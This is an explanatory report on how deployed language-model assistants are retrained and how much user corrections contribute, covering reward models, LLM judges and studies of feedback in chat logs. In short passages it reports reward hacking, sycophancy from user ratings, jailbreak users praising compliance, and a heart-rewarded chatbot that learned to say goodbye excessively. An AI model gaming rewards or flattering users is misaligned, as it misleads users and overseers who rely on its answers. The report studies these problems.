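# Improving deployed language models with less reliance on user corrections

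## How a deployed assistant is updated and where user corrections come in

A language-model assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a neural network that writes replies to what its users type. Its behaviour depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Training starts with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training then turns the network into an assistant, and the developer repeats this stage after release to produce updated versions.

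Before a developer can train a deployed assistant to stop making a mistake, someone or something has to identify the mistake. Users often do this when they complain, edit the answer or rephrase their question. Any such response is a user correction if it marks the answer as wrong or shows how to fix it. Other methods don't need users. For example, the model can grade its own answers, or a program can test them. Researchers are studying how far these methods can replace user corrections, and how many errors go undetected when they do.

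### What a correction changes

Suppose a user asks who the president of South Africa is, and the assistant answers Jacob Zuma, who resigned in February 2018. The user objects that Cyril Ramaphosa took over then. The assistant will usually apologise and use the right name for the rest of the conversation, because each reply takes the whole conversation as its input. But the correction doesn't change the model's weights, so the next person to ask may well get Zuma again. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) write in *Different Feedback, Different Updates* that the adaptation stays inside the current dialogue unless something makes it persist.

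In products with a memory feature, a user may not have to repeat a correction, but other users don't benefit from it. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Claude's memory of a user is chat information in a separate database, which the model can consult much as it would an attached file.

A company can, however, share one store of notes among all its users. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested such a store, made by their own firm, on 97 simulated banking-support tasks, each run four times. After each failure, the agent received the verified solution and wrote itself a rule for next time. Without any change to the weights, success rose from 24.8% to 39.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and to 2.6 times the no-memory level for Mistral Large, an open-weights model. The agents would probably learn less from an ordinary customer's complaint, because in this test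 they repeated the same tasks and saw the correct solution after every failure.

To change the assistant's own default answer for everybody, the developer has to change the weights and release the new version. In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic promises developers who build on Claude that the weights behind a given model name never change and that any updated version gets a new name. Behaviour can still shift slightly because Anthropic may alter the software around the model, such as its safety classifiers. A developer can also rewrite the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation, as OpenAI did in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

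The time between weight updates varies a great deal. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's "Instant" models on February 10, March 3, March 16 and May 28, 2026. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding company Cursor can ship a new version of its Composer model as often as every five hours. Even at that pace, each version stays fixed until the next one replaces it.

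According to Tablan and colleagues, updating a model's weights after every correction requires training infrastructure, risks overwriting old skills with new lessons, and calls for new evaluation and safety testing each time. The user may also be mistaken, and a wrong correction that would have misled one person in a conversation can mislead everyone once it is in the weights.

### One update, step by step

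An update begins with prompts, the requests that the next version should handle better. Real conversations are the obvious source, though permission limits their use. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company may train on consumers' chats unless they opt out, but trains on business or API data only if the customer opts in. Anthropic trains on consumer chats if the user allows it. Under its *Is my data used for model training?*, clicking the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button also lets the company store the whole conversation for up to five years and possibly train on it.

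Raw traffic is too large and repetitive to use in full. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes in unusual detail how Meta took a social chat product through 15 versions, starting from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Meta's engineers filtered conversations for privacy and safety, then removed near-duplicates. They also capped each chat character at 3% of the sample so that a few popular characters would not dominate.

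Each prompt then needs at least one answer, and usually several. The developer can take answers from the log or have the current model write new ones. With new answers, training works on the mistakes the model makes now. Meta also took some candidate answers from a 405-billion-parameter model that it trained in parallel and never deployed.

The next step is to judge the model's answers. The verifier is whatever decides whether an answer is acceptable. Its accuracy matters a great deal because training pushes the model towards whatever the verifier accepts, including errors. In *Learning through Discernment*, a study of small models that retrain every night on their own work, Kongsilp (2026) calls the judgement, rather than the training, the hard part.

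Supervised fine-tuning, one of a few standard forms of training, shows the model a prompt with a good answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more probable. This is the step that first makes a pretrained network behave like an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B before post-training. Asked to complete a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it named George W. Bush, then drifted to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a convention on plant varieties.

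In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and each answer gets a numerical score called the reward. The developer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A program can compute the reward for a sum or a piece of code by checking the result, but no such program exists for a letter of condolence. Even a person would find it hard to write the ideal letter. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that comparing two letters is much easier.

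Two answers to one prompt, with one of them marked as better, make a preference pair. From many thousands of pairs a developer can train a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns the gap between two scores into a prediction: equal scores mean an even chance that people prefer either answer, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The reward model can then score far more answers than people could ever read. (Direct Preference Optimization, or DPO, trains the assistant on the pairs without this second network.)

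A reward model only imitates the people whose choices it learned from. If training pushes hard enough, the assistant's answers exploit flaws in that imitation and earn more reward without improving as intended, which is a form of reward hacking. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. Meta still had trouble with its twelfth version. Its reward model scored that version's answers higher 70.7% of the time on user traffic, well above the usual 50 to 65%, but one of the two measures of user engagement fell by 2.9% in a live trial.

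A candidate therefore goes through separate tests before release. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists question sets with automatic scoring, hands-on trials by staff, safety evaluations and finally an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new model and the company compares their reactions with everyone else's. If the results look good, the new version replaces the old one and its conversations supply prompts for the next update. Some faults appear only after release. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automatic monitoring had picked up a rise in flagged content.

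User corrections can enter this cycle at almost any point. A complaint may point developers to a prompt worth collecting or supply the right answer for supervised fine-tuning. A thumbs-down can lower a reward. Corrections can also be used only for testing. Tech Edition's *OpenAI brings ChatGPT deeper into work tools, voice and browser workflows* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims in conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. Some of that gain may come from how the conversations were chosen. If users flagged them because the older model had erred there, a new model that erred just as often overall but on different questions would also look better.

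### Four sources of judgement

A developer can rely on users, the model itself, programs and documents, or paid annotators for the judging step. Each would judge the answer "Jacob Zuma" in a different way.

A user may reply that Ramaphosa became president in 2018. This correction costs the developer nothing and includes the right answer. Perhaps more often, the user gives only a hint, by rephrasing the question or leaving, and the developer has to interpret it. Reactions of this kind, which appear in the conversation or in behaviour rather than through a rating button, are called implicit feedback. A user who has to ask who the president is may also believe the wrong answer and not correct it.

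The developer can instead show the assistant its own answer under another prompt and ask whether it is correct, or ask the question ten times and take the most common name. These are internal checks because they use no outside information. They take little enough compute to run on every answer. They work if the model learned about Ramaphosa in training and made a mistake, but if its training data are out of date, they may well approve Zuma ten times out of ten. A language model that scores answers or picks the better of two is called an LLM judge, whether it is the assistant itself or a separate model.

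A program could check the name against the current entry in an official list of South African presidents and reject the answer because it doesn't match. This is an external check because the result depends on something outside the model. It would catch this error every time, as long as the list is current and the program finds the right entry, but it couldn't determine whether the reply was too curt.

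Paid annotators can judge both whether an answer is correct and how it is expressed. Liu and colleagues use a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma" and GPT-4 answered Ramaphosa, adding that political positions change and that the user should verify. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. This preference pair is useful but ambiguous, because the better answer was also longer and more cautious. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to favour length. For this reason, Nie and colleagues discarded pairs whose answers differed too much in length or number of emojis.

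Users and annotators are also external checks, because their verdicts come from outside the model, but developers do not trust them equally. Meta used annotators' preferences as the main reward because user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering. Of the user signals the team tried, it ended up using two, a thumbs-up and the user continuing the conversation, and only to help select training examples. However, Meta was trying to make its characters engaging, and a company mainly concerned with factual accuracy might weigh the sources differently.

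### Why a developer might want to depend less on users

If an assistant gives one million answers a month and 10% are wrong, it gives 100,000 wrong answers a month, and the developer does not know which ones they are.

The simplest argument for looking beyond users is that few of them report errors. If one wrong answer in a hundred drew a correction, the developer would hear about 1,000 mistakes and miss 99,000. (The rate is as invented as the assistant.)

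Many users also reportedly cannot see the error. In one experiment by Kongsilp, Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters served simulated customers who could see the conversation but not the database that showed whether their request had gone through. A separate model read the customers' reactions correctly and used them to choose training examples, but 80% of the examples it chose were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. Real customers sometimes find out later that a refund never came, and they may be less polite than simulated ones.

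If people give better ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings will produce sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. After withdrawing an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI wrote in a post that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses. It added that this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

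All three claims are about how people behave, and how much they matter depends on how often people behave that way. A developer could accept all three and still find user corrections worth having. Drawing on Cursor's experience, Jackson and colleagues argue that a company can build a good simulation of the computer a coding assistant works on, but that the person giving the instructions is much harder to simulate, and that training on real users' reactions avoids the need to do so.

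An automatic check that caught half of the hypothetical assistant's errors would find 50,000 of them, far more than the 1,000 found by users. But if it also rejected one right answer in twenty, it would discard 45,000 good answers.

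## Measuring what user corrections contribute

The comparison of 50,000 errors with 1,000 used made-up rates. To decide whether it can rely less on users, a developer needs to measure four rates in its own product: how many wrong answers users correct, how many of those corrections are right, how many would help anyone besides the user who made them, and how often the model could have fixed the error unaided. Researchers have recently learned a fair amount about whether models need corrections, but much less about how many errors users report.

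### Finding feedback in conversation logs

Few users press a rating button, so most of the evidence is in what they type next. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) sorts these replies into five kinds. The table gives an example of each kind, in reply to an assistant that has just named Jacob Zuma as South Africa's current president.

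| Kind of feedback | Possible reply | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | "Great, thanks" | Approval, in this case of a wrong answer |
| Rephrasing | "I meant the president now" | A hint that the answer missed |
| Complaint with a correction | "No, it's Ramaphosa" | The error and a proposed fix |
| Complaint without a correction | "That's wrong" | The error only |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure?" | Doubt, which may be unfounded |

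Studies categorize user feedback slightly differently. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) also count a user asking for something the answer left out as a request for clarification.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the logs with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weights model with 30 billion parameters. They gave it a whole conversation at a time, along with definitions and examples of the five kinds. They instructed it to ignore new questions and ordinary chat, and to list every other user reply with its kind. If it found none, it returned an empty list.

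Researchers then have to check such lists against a human reading. Liu and colleagues labelled the user turns after the opening request in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose users were mostly comparing models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in exchange for their logs. Two of the researchers independently labelled about half the conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 on which kind it was, so people can do this task reasonably well.

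GPT-4o-mini did much worse, finding only 35.9% of the feedback even with worked examples in the prompt. Only 61.1% of the turns it flagged were feedback. It found 69.2% on an easier set of short excerpts that each ended in a reply containing feedback. GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But a developer can't tell how much its search misses unless it labels some of its own conversations.

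### Which users react

The most common user reactions are also the hardest to interpret. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a large Chinese assistant and found 10,337 repeated requests and 4,773 rephrasings, but only 199 complaints and 65 clicks on the dislike button. There were about 76 repeats or rephrasings for every complaint. Some of the users who repeated or rephrased a request had presumably received a bad answer, while others may just have wanted a second version.

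*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 software developers using an internal coding assistant at Google over nine weeks. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on 0.6% of turns. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive based on the developers' wording. Nam and colleagues warn that a user may be frustrated by a correct answer or satisfied with a subtly wrong one.

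User ratings carry some information. In a 2022 chatbot deployment described in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023), 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Paid crowdworkers judged the same messages, and they called the liked ones good more often than other messages and the disliked ones much less often.

All of these rates are shares of users, sessions or turns. A developer needs the share of *wrong answers* that users correct, and measuring that requires an independent check of which answers were wrong.

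There is little evidence on who gives feedback, and *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) describes user research on feedback tools as scarce. One exception is a May 2023 survey of 526 ChatGPT users, reported in *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024). Daily users were more likely than others to give thumbs ratings, and people who had used AI tools before ChatGPT were more likely to write comments. Of the 78 respondents who had given no feedback, about a third didn't know that they could. The sample was young, mostly male and recruited partly through AI forums, so it does not represent ChatGPT's users in 2023 or today.

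Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people for *Feedback by Design* and heard something similar. The five inexperienced users, who included schoolteachers and retired people, often gave up on a bad answer because they didn't know they could give feedback. Experienced users tended to repeat the request, start a new chat or fix the answer themselves. Several said it was hard to explain what was wrong. If these patterns hold more widely, complaints come disproportionately from heavy users with technical experience, and mistakes that mainly affect beginners will be under-reported.

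### What praise is worth

Praise doesn't prove that an answer was good, and training on some of it would reward harmful compliance. Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 requests that led to praise with 1,000 random ones in each of their two datasets, and found the praised exchanges slightly more toxic in both. In the praised exchanges, they saw users praising the model for not refusing an improper request. Some were in the middle of a jailbreak, an attempt to talk the model out of its safety rules, and used praise to encourage it.

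*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a related problem in more than 500,000 user-rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average when a classifier judged that Claude risked distorting their beliefs or making their value judgements for them. This was true even when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were below average when users had acted on Claude's advice, which they often regretted. The raters were self-selected, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. Still, one would expect this pattern if users rate answers before they find out whether the answers were any good.

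Complaints look more trustworthy. Liu and colleagues found that users were not mostly objecting to refusals, which made up less than 3% of answers whether the user complained, praised or did neither.

### Training on answers that address the complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether training improves when developers use the content of users' complaints as well as the prompts that led to them. They collected prompts whose answers had drawn complaints and used GPT-4o-mini to write new answers, either from the prompt alone or after reading the failed answer and the complaint. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, two open models with 7 billion parameters, on sets of 20,000 conversations. As a control, they trained other copies on GPT-4o-mini's answers to randomly chosen prompts.

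On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions, the answers informed by complaints beat the control in three of four combinations of model and dataset. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 6.86 against 6.19 for the control, and Mistral-7B scored 6.32 against 5.96. On WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests from real users, the control did better in all four combinations. With WildChat data, Vicuna-7B scored 23.38 against 28.74 for the control, and Mistral-7B scored 31.80 against 56.16. Mistral-7B had started at −19.01, so it improved greatly with or without the complaints, mostly by imitating a stronger model.

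A simpler recipe, which made praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely without writing new ones, did little for Vicuna-7B on MT-Bench and lowered its WildBench score. (Other ways of training on corrections have done better.)

Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Suppose a user asks for a plot and then asks for a label on the y-axis. The new answer includes the label, so a model trained on it learns to add things the prompt didn't request. Such additions may help when the question is vague but do harm when the user has already specified everything.

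They also used a reward model to compare the two kinds of new answer. On LMSYS prompts, the model scored the answer informed by the complaint higher only 19% of the time, and 48% of the time when its input included the complaint. They concluded from all these results that user feedback is a noisy learning signal.

### Repairing answers with and without the complaint

Don-Yehiya and colleagues suspected that the scoring was at fault. To test this, they planted errors whose correct fix they already knew. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult questions, mainly on software, mathematics and logic, and used Gemini-3-Flash to corrupt each answer in four ways: reversing a cause and its effect, leaving out a crucial detail, swapping a name or number, or inverting a piece of logic. In one example, a database command for deleting inactive accounts loses its condition and deletes every account.

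Gemini-3-Flash also wrote a short, casual complaint about each of the 2,000 errors, including how to fix it. Gemini-3-Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters) then each revised every answer twice, once with the complaint and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. A stronger model, Gemini-3.1-Pro, read the correct fix and judged whether each revision had made it. The researchers repeated the procedure with 1,000 real complaints from public chat logs.

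| Errors | Model revising the answer | Fixed without the complaint | Fixed with the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted | Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Planted | Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real complaints | Gemini-3-Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

(For Qwen3-8B on planted errors the paper's text gives the figures above, but its tables give 49.2% and 80.8%. The gain is large on either count.)

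Vaguer complaints helped less. Naming the problem without giving the fix raised Gemini-3-Flash's success by about 6 points and Qwen3-8B's by 17. Saying only "wrong" raised them by about 3 and 10 points, respectively.

These figures don't measure how much complaints help to identify bad answers. Even the revisions made without feedback started from answers already known to be bad. A developer with a million unlabelled answers would first have to find the bad ones, and Gemini-3-Flash's 86.3% does not show that they can be found without complaints.

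The results on real complaints also need more caution than the table suggests. The test checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, not whether the user was right, which favours a model that has read the request. When people checked a sample of the automatic verdicts, kappa, a measure of agreement, was a strong 0.81 on planted errors but only 0.24 on real complaints. Kappa can be low when nearly all the verdicts are the same, and the usable sample had only 63 cases. Random mistakes in the verdicts would tend to shrink the gap between the two conditions. But the automatic grader may have tended to pass any revision that visibly responded to the complaint, which would widen the gap, and the kappa on real complaints is too low to rule this out. I would therefore give the most weight to the results on planted errors.

 

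### Why LLM judges passed over the repaired answer

Gemini-3.1-Pro compared the two revisions and preferred the one written without the complaint more often than the other, except among Qwen3-8B's revisions of planted errors. For Gemini-3-Flash's revisions of planted errors, the split was 37.8% to 27.2%, and the rest were ties. For real complaints, it was 55.4% to 32.5%.

That could be reasonable if both revisions had fixed the error and one read better, so Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked only at pairs in which the revision made with the complaint fixed the error and the other did not. On planted errors, the judge chose the repaired answer in 54.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's pairs and 80.8% of Qwen3-8B's. On real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%, respectively.

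Part of the explanation is that a model tends to be worse at judging errors it can't fix on its own. When Gemini-3-Flash judged Qwen3-8B's pairs, it was right 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix unaided, but 72.2% of the time on errors it needed the user's complaint to fix. Internal checks are therefore less reliable on the errors where the model most needs help.

An inability to recognize the errors can't fully explain the judge's choices, though. When the planted error was the only difference between two answers, the judge chose the correct one at least 96.6% of the time for every type of error. At those rates it would miss about 30 of the 2,000 errors, yet it failed to choose the repaired answer in about 93 of Gemini-3-Flash's 205 pairs, so the other edits must have affected its choices. Revisions made without a complaint changed tone and formatting more often, and content less often,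 than those made with one. A judge comparing two rewritten database tutorials may well choose the one with the tidier layout even if it still leaves out a condition.

Hong and colleagues found a similar weakness in a test that involved no rewriting. They asked 26 models to predict whether real users had reacted well or badly to an answer, and all missed many of the bad reactions. Claude Opus 4.7, the most accurate overall, recognised 89.1% of the answers users liked and 61.5% of those they didn't. Many of the bad reactions the models missed were to problems such as long-windedness, which a factual check would also miss.

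This makes Liu and colleagues' conclusion less certain. Their reward model compared the same two kinds of answer and may have missed repairs in the same way. Their training results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 scored both benchmarks with the same judging prompt, and a general bias against repaired answers would not by itself produce gains on one and losses on the other. Don-Yehiya and colleagues revised answers without training any model, so they have not shown that the WildBench losses would disappear under a better judge.

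For an audit, asking a judge whether a particular fault is gone is safer than asking which answer is better. The judge's verdicts still need to be calibrated against human labels, as with any verifier.

### From complaints to errors covered

Even a correct complaint may not help other users. For example, one user may ask for a pasta recipe and then object that it isn't vegan, but the next person who asks may want meat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used Gemini-3-Flash to classify whether each real complaint should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question. It classified 47.9% of them that way. A human annotator reviewed 165 of these classifications and agreed with 86.1%. Liu and colleagues describe no such filter, so personal requests may have contributed to their losses on WildBench.

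With this figure the hypothetical assistant's complaints can be followed through. It gives one million answers a month, 100,000 of them wrong. Suppose now, more generously than before, that users correct 5% of the wrong answers and mistakenly dispute 0.5% of the right ones:

- Wrong answers corrected: 5% of 100,000 = 5,000.
- Right answers disputed: 0.5% of 900,000 = 4,500.
- All complaints: 9,500, of which 53% are sound.
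- Sound complaints of general use: 47.9% of 5,000, or about 2,400.

The developer gets about 2,400 useful corrections for 100,000 errors. If its search of the logs found only 35.9% of those corrections, as GPT-4o-mini's did, it would have about 860. Mistaken disputes would also change the result a lot, because right answers far outnumber errors. If users disputed 1% of right answers, 9,000 of the 14,000 complaints would be wrong.

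Coverage of 2.4% may still understate what users contribute, because errors repeat. If 10,000 people ask who South Africa's president is and the model tells them all it is Zuma, a 5% correction rate produces 500 complaints about a single fact, and fixing that fact once removes all 10,000 errors. If users react independently, the chance that at least one of them corrects a mistake made *n* times is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 40% for a mistake made 10 times and over 99% for one made 100 times. User corrections are therefore much better at exposing common mistakes than rare ones.

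The formula fails for errors that users can't see. Kongsilp's simulated customers would have gone on thanking the agent for refunds that never came.

A developer can estimate how many errors users don't report by having experts check a random sample of undisputed answers. In the example, 1,000 such answers would contain about 96 errors. Scaling up to all 990,500 undisputed answers gives an estimate of roughly 95,000 unreported errors, plus or minus about 18,000. The experts need access to whatever would reveal an error, such as the refund database, or they will miss the same errors the customers did.

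## Training directly on what users say and do

The hypothetical assistant's 2,400 useful corrections a month cover few of its errors but may be plenty to train on. Users also give many other kinds of feedback. They keep or delete the code an assistant wrote, ask for a more formal tone or tap a heart, and the developer can record these actions while the product runs. *Position* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning after release, argues that developers who largely ignore such feedback give up performance indefinitely.

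### Rescoring an answer after the user replies

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) presents a way to train a model to answer better the first time, using its ability to fix an answer after a complaint. The method is a form of self-distillation, in which the model acts as its own teacher. It needs only the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message.

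In their simplest example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants YES or NO. The model writes "YES, water is wet." The user objects: "I said YES or NO only." Training then takes four steps:

1. The model computes how probable each token of its answer was, given the conversation up to that point. (A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.)
2. The training program adds the objection to the original prompt, labelled as a future message that should guide the answer.
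3. The model computes the probabilities of the same tokens again. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The program adjusts the weights. Tokens that became more probable in step 3 become more likely in future answers to the original prompt, and tokens that became less probable become less likely.

The size of the push on each token depends on how much its probability changed:

score = log (probability with the user's reply ÷ probability without it)

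As an invented example, suppose the reply raises the probability of "YES" from 90% to 95% and lowers that of the comma after it from 60% to 3%. The scores are about +0.05 and −3.0, so training barely changes the probability of "YES" but makes the comma much less likely. The probability the comma loses goes to other continuations, such as ending the answer there. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

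Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, a subset of the WildChat logs selected for signs of user feedback. The conversations contained about 50,000 user replies. They also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

| Test | Qwen3-4B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, selected conversations | Qwen3-8B, random conversations |
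|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests) | 37.9 → 46.1 | 49.3 → 51.9 | 49.3 → 50.7 |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 81.9 → 83.2 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 83.9 → 84.5 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (mathematics and coding) | 9.0 → 7.8 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| ArenaHard-v2 (creative writing) | 8.0 → 7.9 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 13.7 → 14.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 58.1 → 58.0 | 62.5 → 63.3 | 62.5 → 62.4 |

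Most of the gains are small. The largest is Qwen3-4B's 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but an LLM judge scores that test, and such judges can reward style. Style is less likely to raise scores on IFEval, where a program checks whether responses follow the instructions, and both models gained a little over a point there. Two versions of Olmo3-7B gained at most 1.8 points on any test.

Still, the models do seem to have learned something from the users' replies. Models trained on conversations selected for feedback beat models trained on the same number of random conversations on all five tests. The models also weren't simply copying the logged answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers lowered its AlpacaEval score to 18.9. A company training on its own traffic might do better than these experiments, because users would be reacting to its current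 model's mistakes.

A user's reply that is unrelated to the model's answer does little harm. When the model drafts an email and the user then asks for 27 times 4, nearly every token of the draft scores close to zero. Occasionally a change of subject produces slightly positive scores, as if the user had mildly approved of the answer. This could slightly reinforce errors that users don't notice, such as when someone accepts the wrong answer that Jacob Zuma is president and asks about something else.

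The method also learns personal tastes quickly. In one test, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked them concise and casual. Qwen3-8B both played the user and judged the summaries. After 50 interactions, Qwen3-4B's summaries suited the user better than the original model's over 85% of the time. When the user's tastes reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. Such fast adaptation is useful if each user has a separate copy of the weights. In a shared model, one person's request for a formal email would make "Hey" less likely for everyone.

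A developer can also use rescoring without any users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training a coding model with short hints inserted where it went wrong. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, the hint lists the available tools, and rescoring lowers the probability of the bad choice. However, *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) reports that showing the teacher a complete successful attempt can leave the trained model worse than it started, because the teacher then rewards copying the demonstration. The paper's method instead condenses the later events into brief feedback on each turn.

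### Learning from answers that users disliked

In WildFeedback's labelling, about 12% of conversations showed dissatisfaction and 5% showed satisfaction. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds its training method around the dissatisfied conversations. It starts with preference pairs from 491 conversations in which a user disliked one answer and liked the revision. After that, every disliked answer becomes the worse answer in a pair, and the current model writes the better one after reading the complaint and an instruction to improve. The researchers train the model on these pairs with DPO, have the updated model write new better answers, and repeat.

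DPO compares the model being trained with a frozen copy of itself. For each pair, it computes

s = β × [log (p⁺ ÷ p⁺ of the frozen copy) − log (p⁻ ÷ p⁻ of the frozen copy)]

where p⁺ is the model's probability of writing the better answer, p⁻ is its probability of writing the worse one, and β is a constant that the developer chooses. Training minimises −log σ(s), where σ is the same curve that turns a reward model's lead of one point into a 73% prediction. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the disliked answer to the new one.

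If a model writes both answers in every pair, the answers tend to become more alike as it improves, and it learns less from them. Keeping the old, disliked answer preserves the contrast. But DRIFT doesn't check that the new answer is better. Wang and colleagues prove that a small training step should improve the model on average, but the proof assumes that the new answer is better by some minimum margin in a fair share of pairs. The new answer is likely to be better when the user writes "No, it's Ramaphosa". If the user writes only "That's wrong", the model may well answer Zuma again, and DPO will treat the second Zuma answer as better than the first.

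The researchers tested Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. After two rounds of training on all the disliked answers, scores on WildBench, the test of detailed real requests, rose from 48.66 to 51.69 for the smaller model and from 55.08 to 58.30 for the larger. Liu and colleagues' complaint-informed answers did worse than their control on the same benchmark.

The AlpacaEval results are less encouraging. The 7B model's win rate rose from 37.69% to 46.64%, but only from 39.73% to 42.72% once the scoring corrected for answer length. Training on the 491 starting pairs alone had already brought the length-corrected rate to 42.06%. For the 14B model, that rate was 45.78% after the starting pairs and 44.93% after two rounds with the disliked answers, so the extra training didn't help on this measure.

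Wang and colleagues found that the WildBench gain changed little when the model wrote its new answers without seeing the user's complaint. They also ran DRIFT on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers and no user was involved, and GPT-4's scores worked about as well as users' reactions. The 14B model's best gain on WildBench was 4.19 points with UltraFeedback and 3.29 with real users' dissatisfaction. For the 7B model, the gains were 2.25 and 3.03 points respectively.

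DRIFT may therefore mainly need a supply of poor answers, and users are one way to find them. A useful test would be to use old answers that nobody disliked as the rejected ones, but neither of the rival methods in the study does this. One of them trains the model to prefer answers that users praised over its own. It lowered the 7B model's WildBench score to 37.86 in two rounds, perhaps because it taught a newer model to imitate ChatGPT's older answers.

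### Rewarding a heart

Both methods so far learned from old logs. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained Meta's chatbot on reactions from its own users and tested the results live. They chose the Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Users added one to only about 0.1% of messages, but those who did were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, and this link was stronger than the one for a thumbs-up.

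The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They used one million messages and raised the share with hearts to 10% so that the model had enough examples of them. Across ten versions of the chatbot that had not been trained for hearts, the model's average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests.

They then used the prediction as a reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (0.3). Each version answered at least one million live prompts.

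| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase raised the chatbot's rate from about 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128. The 9.7% increase is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%.

People often give a heart when they end a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. Training therefore taught the model to say goodbye more, and with the higher weight it sometimes did so in every reply to a user who was typing gibberish. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

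Apart from the goodbyes, the main change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Han and colleagues also report that the predictor was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones and sometimes scored proper refusals lower. They concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. The version with the lower weight may be a reasonable compromise for a company that wants a friendlier chatbot, but it would do little to help a developer fix factual errors, such as a wrong name for a president.

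### Updating a coding model every few hours

Cursor's users react to something more concrete, because they are usually about to run the code. The company first trained on live reactions with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

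0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best when it makes no suggestion if it estimates the chance of acceptance at less than 25%. The trained version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. On the same traffic, users would accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and have fewer to dismiss.

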